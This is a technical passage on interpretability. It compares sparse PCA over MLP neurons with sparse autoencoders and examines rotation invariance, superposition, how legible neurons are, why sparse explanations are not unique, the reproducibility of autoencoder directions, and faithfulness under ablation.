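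The rotation changes the covariance matrix from S to QSQᵀ. The components of ordinary PCA rotate with it and keep their variances and scores, but those of sparse PCA do not. Suppose the covariance table for the four neurons described a residual stream with four coordinates instead, and let the rows of Q be its four principal components. The rotated covariance matrix is diagonal, with variances 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The best two sparse components are then single coordinates, which together explain 90% of the variance with two nonzero coefficients instead of four. Written in the original coordinates, these same components are the dense vectors (1,1,1,1)/2 and (1,1,−1,−1)/2. Two copies of the same model therefore have different sparsest explanations only because of an arbitrary choice of Q.

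In trained models, the axes of the residual stream are not quite interchangeable. Caples and Neuhaus report that some coordinates have much larger values than others, although theories of the transformer predict that none should be special. Earlier research at Anthropic ruled out several causes of these outlier channels and attributed them, by elimination, to Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Adam adjusts the size of each parameter's update separately, based on that parameter's recent gradients, so training depends on the axes even though the architecture does not.

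A coordinate with large values need not have a clear meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) found that the residual stream coordinates of small language models were no more interpretable than random directions. Yet outlier channels can easily distort the results of sparse PCA. If one of 768 uncorrelated coordinates has a standard deviation of 20 and the rest have 1, that coordinate alone accounts for 34% of the variance, so a single nonzero coefficient would seem to explain a third of the layer. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes this artefact but doesn't make the axes any less arbitrary.

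### More features than neurons

Even in the neuron basis, the network's features may not match any small set of components. Researchers have long observed polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several possible causes, one of which is that the features lie along perpendicular directions that differ from the neuron axes. The right rotation would then separate them, and sparse PCA might find it if each feature involves few neurons. Superposition is a more serious obstacle because there are more features than neurons, so no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

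The smallest example has three features, A, B and C, stored in two neurons. Exactly one feature is active on each input, and each feature is active on a third of the inputs. The table gives each neuron's value minus its average, so some entries are negative.

| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three vectors have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. Neuron 1 has variance (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5, and neuron 2 has variance (0 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.5. Their covariance is (0 − 0.43 + 0.43)/3 = 0. The covariance matrix is therefore half the identity, so every direction has the same variance and PCA has no preferred axes.

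The two sparsest components are the neurons. They reproduce the activations perfectly with two nonzero coefficients, so they satisfy the criterion. The first component matches feature A, but the second is zero for A, positive for B and negative for C. An investigator would conclude that the layer represents one feature and a contrast between B and C. If we rotated all three feature vectors by 15 degrees, neither component would match any feature. No pair of perpendicular components can match more than one feature, because the lines through the three vectors are 60 degrees apart.

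A better sparse PCA algorithm would not help, because the covariance matrix contains no information about the features. Activations spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 would have the same covariance matrix.

An SAE can recover all three features because it can have more directions than neurons and has its own nonlinearity. Suppose its dictionary contains the three feature vectors. When A is active, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The SAE replaces negative values with zero, which leaves 1, 0 and 0, so only the direction for A is active and the reconstruction is exact.

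This works only when no two features are active at once. If A and B were active together, the same SAE would assign each of them 0.5 instead of 1. If all three were active, their vectors would add up to zero, which no decoder could distinguish from the absence of all three. Cunningham and colleagues explain that superposition therefore benefits a network only if each feature is rarely active. A layer with thousands of neurons can fit many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has neurons, so the interference between any two can be much smaller than in this example.

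### The 2023 comparison with PCA

Cunningham and colleagues compared SAEs with several older methods on the residual streams of small Pythia language models. GPT-4 wrote a description of each direction based on passages where the direction was active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the direction's activity on other passages. The interpretability score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

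In the early layers, the SAE directions scored far higher for interpretability than principal components, ICA components, random directions or single coordinates. The advantage shrank in later layers. ICA did about as well by layer 4, and the SAE was barely ahead in the final layer. Among the SAE directions, the interpretability score had a correlation of only 0.02 with variance, which PCA maximises, but about 0.2 with skewness, which is high when a direction is usually inactive and occasionally very active.

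The researchers also tested causal effects with sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must predict the recipient's name. They changed the name, recorded the new scores at one layer, and copied a limited number of them into the model while it processed the original sentence. They needed to copy fewer scores with SAE directions than with principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the changed sentence. An autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

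These SAEs reconstructed the layers poorly. Replacing one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40, an increase in loss of 0.47. On MLP neurons, the method still found many directions that were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were never active. In some dictionaries with twice as many directions as neurons, fewer than half of the directions were active enough to score.

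The comparison was an important early argument for SAEs, but it is weak evidence against sparse PCA over neurons. Its main tests used dense components in the residual stream, where neuron sparsity has no clear meaning. Cunningham and colleagues also found that individual directions were about as interpretable in dictionaries with fewer directions than the residual stream has dimensions as in larger dictionaries. The larger dictionaries mainly reconstructed more of the activation. Part of the SAEs' advantage may therefore have come from choosing better axes rather than having more of them.

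### Changing the axes without adding any

Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, tested how much changing the axes alone can improve sparse reconstruction. Their method, CEDAR, learns a single rotation for a whole dataset. It subtracts the mean from each vector, rotates the result, keeps the k coordinates with the largest absolute values, sets the rest to zero and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. It starts with every coordinate kept and gradually reduces k to 10, then varies k at random so that the rotation doesn't become specialised to one value.

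CEDAR's zeros are in the scores, as in an SAE, so each of its directions may involve every original coordinate. The researchers applied it to the vectors that vision-language models compute for images, not to the neurons of language models. The main test used 768-dimensional vectors from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and compared CEDAR with four types of SAE, each with 6,144 directions. The table shows how many directions each method used per image to explain 75% or 65% of the variance, and how many bits it takes to specify which ones.

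| Method | Active directions, 75% | Active directions, 65% | Bits, 75% | Bits, 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | 11.5 | 2.7 | 83 | 23 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 4.2 | 1.6 | 48 | 19 |
| TopK SAE | 7.0 | 2.8 | 75 | 32 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 8.1 | 3.4 | 86 | 39 |
| ReLU SAE | 27.3 | 6.8 | 247 | 73 |

At the lower accuracy, CEDAR used 1.7 times as many directions as the best SAE, but it chose them from a shorter list, which made up for much of the difference in bits. At the higher accuracy, it used 2.7 times as many. An SAE's extra directions therefore seem to matter more as the tolerance tightens, and 25% is still a loose tolerance. In the three-feature example, no rotation can average fewer than 1.67 nonzero scores per input, whereas a dictionary of three directions needs one.

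Kubaty and colleagues also asked 21 people to rate image captions that another model had generated from sparse vectors. Captions made from only the largest of the original coordinates rarely described the image. Captions made from only the largest coordinates after the learned rotation received ratings close to those for the full vectors. In a second study with 23 people, participants preferred CEDAR's lists of concepts to those of the Matryoshka SAE. Each study used ten images or fewer. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent mixing of concepts comes from badly aligned axes rather than from a shortage of dimensions.

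### Neurons look more legible in 2026

In an MLP, the neurons may already be good axes. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier circuit studies had often compared SAEs with MLP outputs instead of neurons, which made the original coordinates look worse than they are. In their verb-agreement test, neurons came close to SAE directions with a standard method of ranking units and matched them with a more accurate one. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and freezing them removed nearly all of it. Circuits of SAE directions needed to be about as large.

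These circuits show that few neurons matter for a particular task, but not that each neuron has one meaning. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, examines what individual neurons mean. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", because modern neurons can use both. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, even by its most generous measure.

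Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer architectures, and argues that researchers mistook ordinary generalisation for superposition. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the end result might call its inputs unrelated. But a flexible idea of what counts as related also makes the 90% figure imprecise. Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one views as a single thing.

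In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. On every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts to zero, which left 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

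They then used AI agents to write descriptions of individual neurons. A language model given only a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant computational role, but some were polysemantic.

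The pruning result looks less favourable when measured by the number of neurons instead of the percentage. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched in their test because it is active on every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%.

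testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different doubt, that neurons may be easy to describe on ordinary text and much harder on unusual inputs. The post suggests testing random phrases, malicious prompts and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

Most of this work studies what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. The same neuron could still contribute different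 concepts on different occasions, so this figure doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. Shone and Dunlap also confirmed that facts are spread across neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented related concepts.

Researchers still disagree about superposition in MLPs. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on context. They add that even a perfect set of features would interfere in the residual stream, because every layer has to read and write through its limited number of dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees about the residual stream but expects no superposition in the neurons, partly because superposition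 everywhere would create too much noise and partly because the need to save space is much greater in the residual stream. The two positions conflict only about the MLP, where counting neurons makes sense.

### Components made of legible neurons

If most neurons are interpretable, the main objection to reading a sparse component through its neurons is much weaker. By Cammarata's estimate, a component that uses one pole of each of 20 neurons would include, on average, about two poles that lack a single main function. An investigator could usually name such a component from the other 18.

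The component's effect on the model is also easy to work out. Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Raising the component's score by 1 therefore adds the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's loading. If the loadings are sparse, the sum has only a few terms, and a reader can inspect each one.

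Neuron descriptions are most reliable for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A component's score is a sum over all activations, including the weak ones that the descriptions fit less well. On most tokens, a score may therefore combine many small values that no description explains, so an investigator should check a component's name against typical inputs as well as extreme ones.

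None of this shows that a layer needs components as well as neurons. Legible neurons already provide an explanation in which every direction has a cardinality of one. Components improve on it only if groups of neurons vary together, so that one score can replace several. The pruning result may even be evidence against components, because the 320 neurons that matter can differ from token to token, while a fixed set of 30 components with 20 neurons each covers at most 600 neurons across all tokens. If the strong activations of different neurons are largely unrelated, a few components will explain little. In the extreme case of 4,096 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, 30 components would explain 0.7% of the variance.

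Neurons still need to be grouped in some way. Arora and colleagues consider their circuits still too large for people to interpret easily and call for a principled way to cluster the neurons. When they traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of a whole group altered the model's top prediction for five of the six groups.

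Sparse PCA on one layer would not have found these groups. The six neurons in the "capital" group were in six different layers, and no group had more than two neurons in the same layer. An investigator could stack the activations of several layers into one matrix and run sparse PCA on it, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

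## Why several different explanations can pass the test

An explanation is unique if the data and the criterion allow only one, apart from the order and signs of the components. Counting nonzero coefficients over neurons fixes the axes but doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Some neurons may be interchangeable, the algorithm may stop at an inferior solution, which neurons appear may depend on the investigator's settings, and a different sample of text gives a different covariance matrix. A longer search can find a better solution, and more data reduces sampling error. Interchangeable neurons are a property of the network, so neither remedy makes one of them the right choice.

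### Interchangeable neurons

Suppose three neurons each have variance 1, every pair has correlation 0.9, and each component may use only two neurons. The component (1,1,0)/√2, which uses neurons 1 and 2, has variance 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, or 63.3% of the total of 3. The other two pairs give equally good explanations, so the choice of neurons 1 and 2 is arbitrary, and a reader may wrongly conclude that neuron 3 does something else. The number of ties grows quickly with the size of the group. With ten such neurons and a limit of five, there are 252 equally good choices.

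The tie remains if the loadings can differ from the weights. The score computed from neurons 1 and 2 then predicts 95% of the variance of each of those neurons and 85% of neuron 3's, or 91.8% of the total variance. The dense component explains 93.3%, only slightly more than any pair. Retained performance can sometimes break the tie. If later layers depend mainly on neuron 3, a component that includes it will retain more performance because it reconstructs that neuron more accurately. If later layers use only the sum of the three neurons, all the pairs remain equally good.

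Which explanations pass also depends on the form of the penalty. If two neurons have identical activations, a weight of 1 on either gives the same score and the same L1 penalty as a weight of 0.5 on each. Splitting the weight lowers the ridge penalty from 1 to 0.5, so the elastic net tends to keep both neurons. A penalty on the number of neurons favours keeping only one.

Even an exhaustive search of a tiny network can find several equally good explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They checked every subnetwork and looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. Many subnetworks computed XOR perfectly, and each allowed several consistent interpretations. These explanations were circuits rather than sparse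 components, and XOR's four possible inputs constrain an explanation much less than a million tokens would.

### Inferior solutions

Sparse PCA objectives are non-convex, so an algorithm can stop at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. The solution it reaches can depend on where it starts, as it did for sparse loadings on Park and colleagues' three-neuron matrix.

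Park and colleagues then tested different starting points on 1,800 simulated datasets, each with 100 observations and either 50 or 500 variables. For each method, they compared a single run started from the principal components with the best of 20 runs, which included that run and 19 from random starting points. The best of 20 identified the truly zero coefficients and recovered the scores more accurately, especially when the data came from sparse weights. But the choice of start made no difference to the variance explained, so researchers could not detect the mistakes from that measure.

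They also made the same comparison on the personality questionnaire and the gene expression readings described earlier.

| Data and method | Variance explained, principal component start | Variance explained, best of 20 starts | Nonzero coefficients in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, sparse weights | 32.3% | 32.3% | 100% |
| Personality, sparse loadings | 25.9% | 27.3% | not reported |
| Genes, sparse weights | 36.6% | 36.6% | 28.3% |
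| Genes, sparse loadings | 16.3% | 16.4% | 57.3% |

The two explanations in the third row explained the same amount of variance but shared little more than a quarter of their nonzero weights. Picking genes at random would give an overlap of about 10%. Their scores were more alike, with a congruence (cosine similarity) of 0.685, but researchers usually require 0.85 to call components fairly similar. On the questionnaire, the starting point changed what one of the components with sparse loadings seemed to mean. When the algorithm started from the principal components, only 11 of that component's 24 items measured extraversion, and the rest came from all four other traits. In the best of 20 runs, 17 items measured extraversion.

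The gene data had far more variables than people, so many different sets of weights could produce exactly the same scores. The questionnaire had more people than items, and its sparse weights agreed completely. Activation matrices usually have far more rows than columns, so they should behave more like the questionnaire, except where neurons are nearly redundant.

The remedy is to run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the solution with the best objective. If one start in ten leads to the best solution, 20 random starts miss it 12% of the time and 100 starts miss it 0.003% of the time. Nobody knows the true proportion in advance, so even 100 starts may miss the best solution. Chen reports that rotating the components before shrinking them makes the result more stable across starting points and sparsity settings, but that method can also stop at a local optimum.

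### Settings and samples

Even a perfect algorithm would return different neurons under different settings. In the earlier example, a fifth neuron has variance 1.5 and is uncorrelated with the other four. It is the best choice if a component may use only one neuron, but it is left out if the component may use two. Dividing every neuron by its standard deviation gives all five the same variance, so they tie for the best one-neuron component.

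The number of components can also create a tie. Two components describe the original four-neuron layer as two pairs. A third component could be the difference between neurons 1 and 2 or the difference between neurons 3 and 4, since each has variance 0.2. Any mixture of the two differences would explain as much variance, so the subspace spanned by the three components isn't unique either.

The choice of penalty can also change which description counts as sparsest. In *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using Lᵖ Losses and Related Inference Problems*, Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022) constructed an example with seven variables and two components, in which four of the 14 loadings were zero. Minimising the sum of the square roots of the loadings' absolute values recovered these loadings, but minimising the sum of the absolute values, as the L1 penalty does, gave a different solution with fewer zeros.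 The two criteria gave similar results in most of their other simulations and real datasets. They recommend starting with absolute values, which are easier to optimise, and using square roots as a check.

No single setting is correct in these cases, because each one defines a different problem. An investigator can vary the settings over a reasonable range and report which neurons appear at every setting tried.

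Sampling can also change which pair the algorithm returns. Even if the three interchangeable neurons have exactly equal true correlations, the measured correlations will differ by chance, and the algorithm will return the pair with the highest one. For roughly Gaussian activations, the standard error of a correlation of 0.9 is about 0.006 with 1,000 independent inputs and 0.0002 with a million. Suppose the true correlations are 0.901, 0.900 and 0.899. With a million inputs, the algorithm will nearly always select the same pair, even though that pair explains only 0.07 percentage points more variance than the worst.

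More data from the same source can't settle which source to use. Two neurons may rise and fall together in news articles but vary separately in computer code, so they would look interchangeable in one dataset and distinct in the other.

### When sparsity selects one basis

Reconstruction error is the same for every rotation of the leading components, so it can't be used to choose between them. Chen compares this with a regression that has more variables than observations, where many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly but requiring sparsity may leave only one. Similarly, a column-sparse subspace may have a unique sparsest basis. Row sparsity doesn't narrow the choice of basis, because rows of zeros stay zero under any rotation. The criterion studied here counts individual coefficients, so it can distinguish between rotations.

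The four-neuron layer has a unique sparsest basis. Every direction in its two-component subspace has the form (a, a, b, b), with only two nonzero coefficients when a or b is zero, which gives the two pairs. Liu and colleagues prove a more general result. If each variable has a nonzero loading on at most one component, and no component is a combination of the others, the sparse loadings are unique up to order and sign. This holds for both criteria in their example, even when the scores are allowed to be correlated.

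When components overlap, the sparsest description may not be unique. In the three-neuron matrix of Park and colleagues, the middle neuron loads on both components. The plane of possible loadings contains three directions with a zero: (1.41, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1.41) and (1, 0, −1). Any two of these reproduce the data with four nonzero loadings, which gives three equally sparse descriptions. Only the first two directions together give uncorrelated scores, so requiring this makes the answer unique, but it also adds an assumption about the network.

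Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, take a statistical approach. They assume that hidden factors generated the data and ask when PCA followed by a varimax rotation recovers them. Their conditions for the factor scores are:

- the inputs are independent draws from the same distribution
- the scores of different factors are independent of each other
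- every factor has variance 1, which only fixes the scale
- every factor has a kurtosis above 3.

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian variable and higher for one that is usually near its mean but occasionally far from it. A score that is 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 8.1, but if it is 1 on half of them, the kurtosis is 1. Under these conditions, the rotation that maximises the expected varimax criterion recovers the factors up to order and sign. Independent Gaussian factors with equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so no method could identify them from the scores alone.

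Rohe and Zeng also prove that any variable with finite fourth moments that is zero with probability above 5/6, but not always zero, has a kurtosis above 3. Sparsity can therefore replace the last condition. In the 1930s, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation with the most zeros. Statisticians objected that all rotations fit equally well, but Rohe and Zeng's result explains why the practice worked.

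The same result applies to loadings, with neurons taking the place of inputs. Components of 20 neurons in a layer of 4,096 easily meet the sparsity condition, because 99.5% of their loadings are zero. The independence condition is less plausible. It requires that knowing whether a neuron belongs to one component doesn't help predict whether it belongs to another, but neurons with related functions may well share several components. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Varimax still finds the pairs in the four-neuron layer, which violates the conditions because every neuron belongs to exactly one pair.

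*Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) also assumes independent factors with high kurtosis, but computes the rotation one row at a time. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) tests the limits of these assumptions by examining what happens when the number of factors grows or their kurtosis approaches 3, but does not determine exactly where those limits are.

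Thurstone also devised a visual check, which here means plotting each neuron's loadings on one component against its loadings on another. If the sparse basis is real, most points lie near the origin and the rest form two streaks along the axes. Thurstone warned that a round cloud of points "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". Rohe and Zeng found such streaks in data on which words appear in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, and varimax aligned the streaks with the axes. With 30 components, there are 435 plots to inspect.

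None of these results resolves the tie between the three neurons. Their leading component is the single direction (1,1,1)/√3, so there is nothing to rotate. The tie arises only when the limit on neurons excludes one of the three.

### Evidence from sparse autoencoders

Researchers have studied reproducibility much more closely for SAEs than for sparse PCA. SAEs have more directions and are sparse in their scores, so the percentages below do not estimate the reproducibility of sparse PCA. But both methods involve non-convex optimization, and the results of both are easy to over-interpret.

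*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs with about 33,000 directions each, trained on an MLP of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. The paper matches their directions one to one and counts a pair as shared if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of the directions were shared, and the figure was 30% for larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared directions had accurate descriptions, so an accurate description is not evidence that a direction will reappear in another training run.

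Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They matched the directions of SAEs from separate runs on a language model and found an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of directions active. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the average would also be 0.80 if 60% of directions matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5.

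Song and colleagues also draw on a theorem that guarantees a unique dictionary if no two different codes with at most k active directions produce the same activation. The theorem relies on a special set of examples whose size is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k directions from the dictionary. For 16 directions with three active, that is 940,800 examples. For 16,384 directions with 64 active, the number has more than 360 digits. Smaller datasets may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

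Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs of that larger size on a layer of GPT-2. About 52% of directions reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable directions contributed less to the model's performance, since removing some of them raised the loss less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Even with longer training, about 8% of directions were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

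Although the unstable directions rarely reappeared individually, together they spanned similar subspaces in different runs. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern using 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features in nearly every run, but a direction learned for the plane in one run reappeared in only about a quarter of the others. This is the same rotation problem, confined to part of the space, though the researchers caution that it may not explain every unstable direction in a real model.

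*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows how far performance and reproducibility can diverge. It compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the share of directions that matched the reference, using the same 0.7 threshold.

| Training tokens | Standard (ReLU) SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
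|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

With 25 to 50 million tokens, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions about as well as the reference did, but most of their directions were different. The percentage of matching directions shouldn't be judged against 100%, because even two SAEs trained on the full data might not match completely. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data eventually leads to the same directions if, among other conditions, the best solution is unique and training finds it. More data removes sampling error, but it doesn't make the best solution unique or ensure that training finds it.

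### Checking stability

An investigator can fit sparse components on several separate sets of documents, with many starting points for each, and count how often each neuron appears. Because the order and signs of the components are arbitrary, the investigator has to match them across fits before comparing them. In the three-neuron example with exact ties, each pair would appear in about a third of the fits and each neuron in about two thirds. These low frequencies would result from the tie and would not mean that the neurons are unimportant.

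A comparison of fits should include scores as well as weights. The components on neurons 1 and 2 and on neurons 1 and 3 have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so they would count as different under the threshold used for SAEs. Yet their scores have a correlation of 0.97. If the weights differ between fits but the scores agree, the likely cause is that some neurons are interchangeable. If both differ, the fits reflect different patterns in the activations.

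Interchangeable neurons are best reported as a group, for example as "any two of neurons 1, 2 and 3". This names more neurons than the criterion requires, but it is more accurate and hardly longer. When explanations are nearly tied, the investigator has to choose how much loss of performance to ignore.

If the components rotate from fit to fit within a stable subspace, the investigator can report the subspace instead of the individual components. This loses much of the benefit of sparsity, because a subspace doesn't provide a short list of neurons for each component. Reporting the subspace also doesn't help when neurons are interchangeable, because components on different pairs of neurons span different subspaces.

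Another option is to keep only the directions that recur across SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the ones that reappeared most often to build a new SAE, which they trained briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and its directions were far more stable. But selecting for stability can discard real structure. When they trained this kind of SAE further, some of its directions became less stable, which suggests that unstable directions can help with reconstruction.

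A stability check should include an untrained network as a control. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random parameters. Automated descriptions of these SAEs' directions could still score well, but few of the directions reappeared between runs. Sparse PCA needs its own control because a random network's activations can also have a stable covariance matrix. The components would then be reproducible even though the network had learned nothing.

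### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Having several equally good descriptions is not necessarily a defect. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard under which an explanation only has to predict a network's behaviour or let people control it. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's directions as a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. On this view, someone monitoring the shared signal of the three neurons can use any pair, because the scores are almost the same.

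This reply works only where the descriptions agree on the predictions that matter. The pairs give similar predictions on ordinary inputs, where the three neurons rise and fall together, but not under interventions that separate the neurons. Raising neuron 3 by 1 while holding the others fixed doesn't change the score computed from neurons 1 and 2, but it raises the score computed from neurons 1 and 3 by 0.71. An investigator who plans to edit individual neurons therefore has to test which of them the later layers respond to, because this can't be determined from the recorded activations.

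## Why a sparse explanation can misdescribe the network

An explanation can be short, explain most of the variance and come out the same in every fit, but still be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't describe what the network uses in its computation. The simplest cause is that sparse PCA discards small variations in the activations first, and later layers may depend on them.

### Variance and use

Suppose the layer after the four neurons depends only on neuron 1 minus neuron 2. This difference has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The two sparse components together reconstruct neurons 1 and 2 as their average, as do the two dense ones, so the reconstructed difference is always zero. The table compares several descriptions of the four neurons, and its last column gives the share of the difference's variance that each reconstruction retains.

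| Components | Nonzero weights | Variance explained | Difference kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dense components | 8 | 90% | 0% |
| The two pairs | 4 | 90% | 0% |
| Neuron 1 and neuron 3, with separate loadings | 2 | 82% | 10% |
| The two pairs, and neuron 3 minus neuron 4 | 6 | 95% | 0% |
| The two pairs, and neuron 1 minus neuron 2 | 6 | 95% | 100% |
| Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 alone | 2 | 5% | 100% |

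The next layer needs only the component in the last row, but PCA would rank it third at best. Measuring retained performance reveals the problem: with only the two pairs, the next layer receives the same value as it would from the mean activation, so the share of loss recovered is zero. But this measurement doesn't identify the missing component, and in a large layer it could take a long time to find it by adding components in order of variance.

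A similar gap appears in a real model. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues placed a linear channel limited to 24 learned directions alongside an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. These directions spanned almost the same subspace as the top 24 principal components. Yet removing the learned directions from the activations multiplied the model's loss by 7.5, while removing the principal components multiplied it by 2.8.

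Two subspaces can be close without being interchangeable. If two directions are 10 degrees apart, removing one leaves 17% of the amplitude of any signal along the other. If the signal is strong, later layers may still be able to use what remains, which is one possible explanation of the result. If the original loss were 2.5, a 7.5-fold increase would bring it to 18.75, whereas guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 256,000 tokens gives a loss of about 12.5. Removing the subspace therefore probably not only withheld information but also gave later layers activations unlike any from training, which led the model to assign high probability to wrong tokens.

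Deng and colleagues also tried to remove the same information through the SAE, but removing the 787 SAE directions most closely aligned with the subspace multiplied the loss by only 2.9. Removing 2,048 directions related to topic barely changed the accuracy of classifying exam questions by topic, while removing the 24-dimensional subspace lowered it from 98.7% to chance. They conclude that part of the activation is important to the model but unsuited to sparse description. This fits the finding of Sun and colleagues that dense latents have functions. However, "sparse" here refers to scores, and the experiment was on the residual stream, so it does not show whether an equally important part of an MLP layer could have components with few neurons.

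### When one component dominates

A very high share of variance explained can hide large errors. If the first principal component holds a share w₁ of the variance and a method reconstructs that component almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is approximately the total unexplained share divided by 1 − w₁. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. An easy way to make such errors visible is to report variance explained both with and without the first component.

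Ablation, or removing part of a description and observing the effect on the network, can also mislead. In the same study, different SAEs rebuilt the first principal component from different groups of directions. The parts of these directions perpendicular to the component cancelled out. Removing one direction disturbed the cancellation and raised the loss, which made the direction look important. In four models, removing only the perpendicular part reproduced 88 to 100% of the average increase in loss. A ranking of directions by ablation may therefore reflect how a particular SAE happened to divide up the component. Sparse components whose loadings are not perpendicular could cancel in the same way.

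The researchers also tried to fix this by removing the first principal component before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5% of the 50 most important directions then reappeared in another training run, compared with 4 to 39.5% without the fix. The reconstructions also degraded the models by up to 44% less. However, the description has to include one extra component on every token, and the fix did little for the rest of the dictionary. The overall share of directions that reappeared stayed between 44 and 68%.

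### Equal error, different signals

The two descriptions with 95% in the table have the same reconstruction error and the same number of nonzero weights, but only one keeps the signal that the next layer uses. Similarly, *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two SAE reconstructions can have equal squared error and equally sparse codes, yet each can be better than the other for predicting some quantity. Minimising the error therefore cannot determine which one to prefer.

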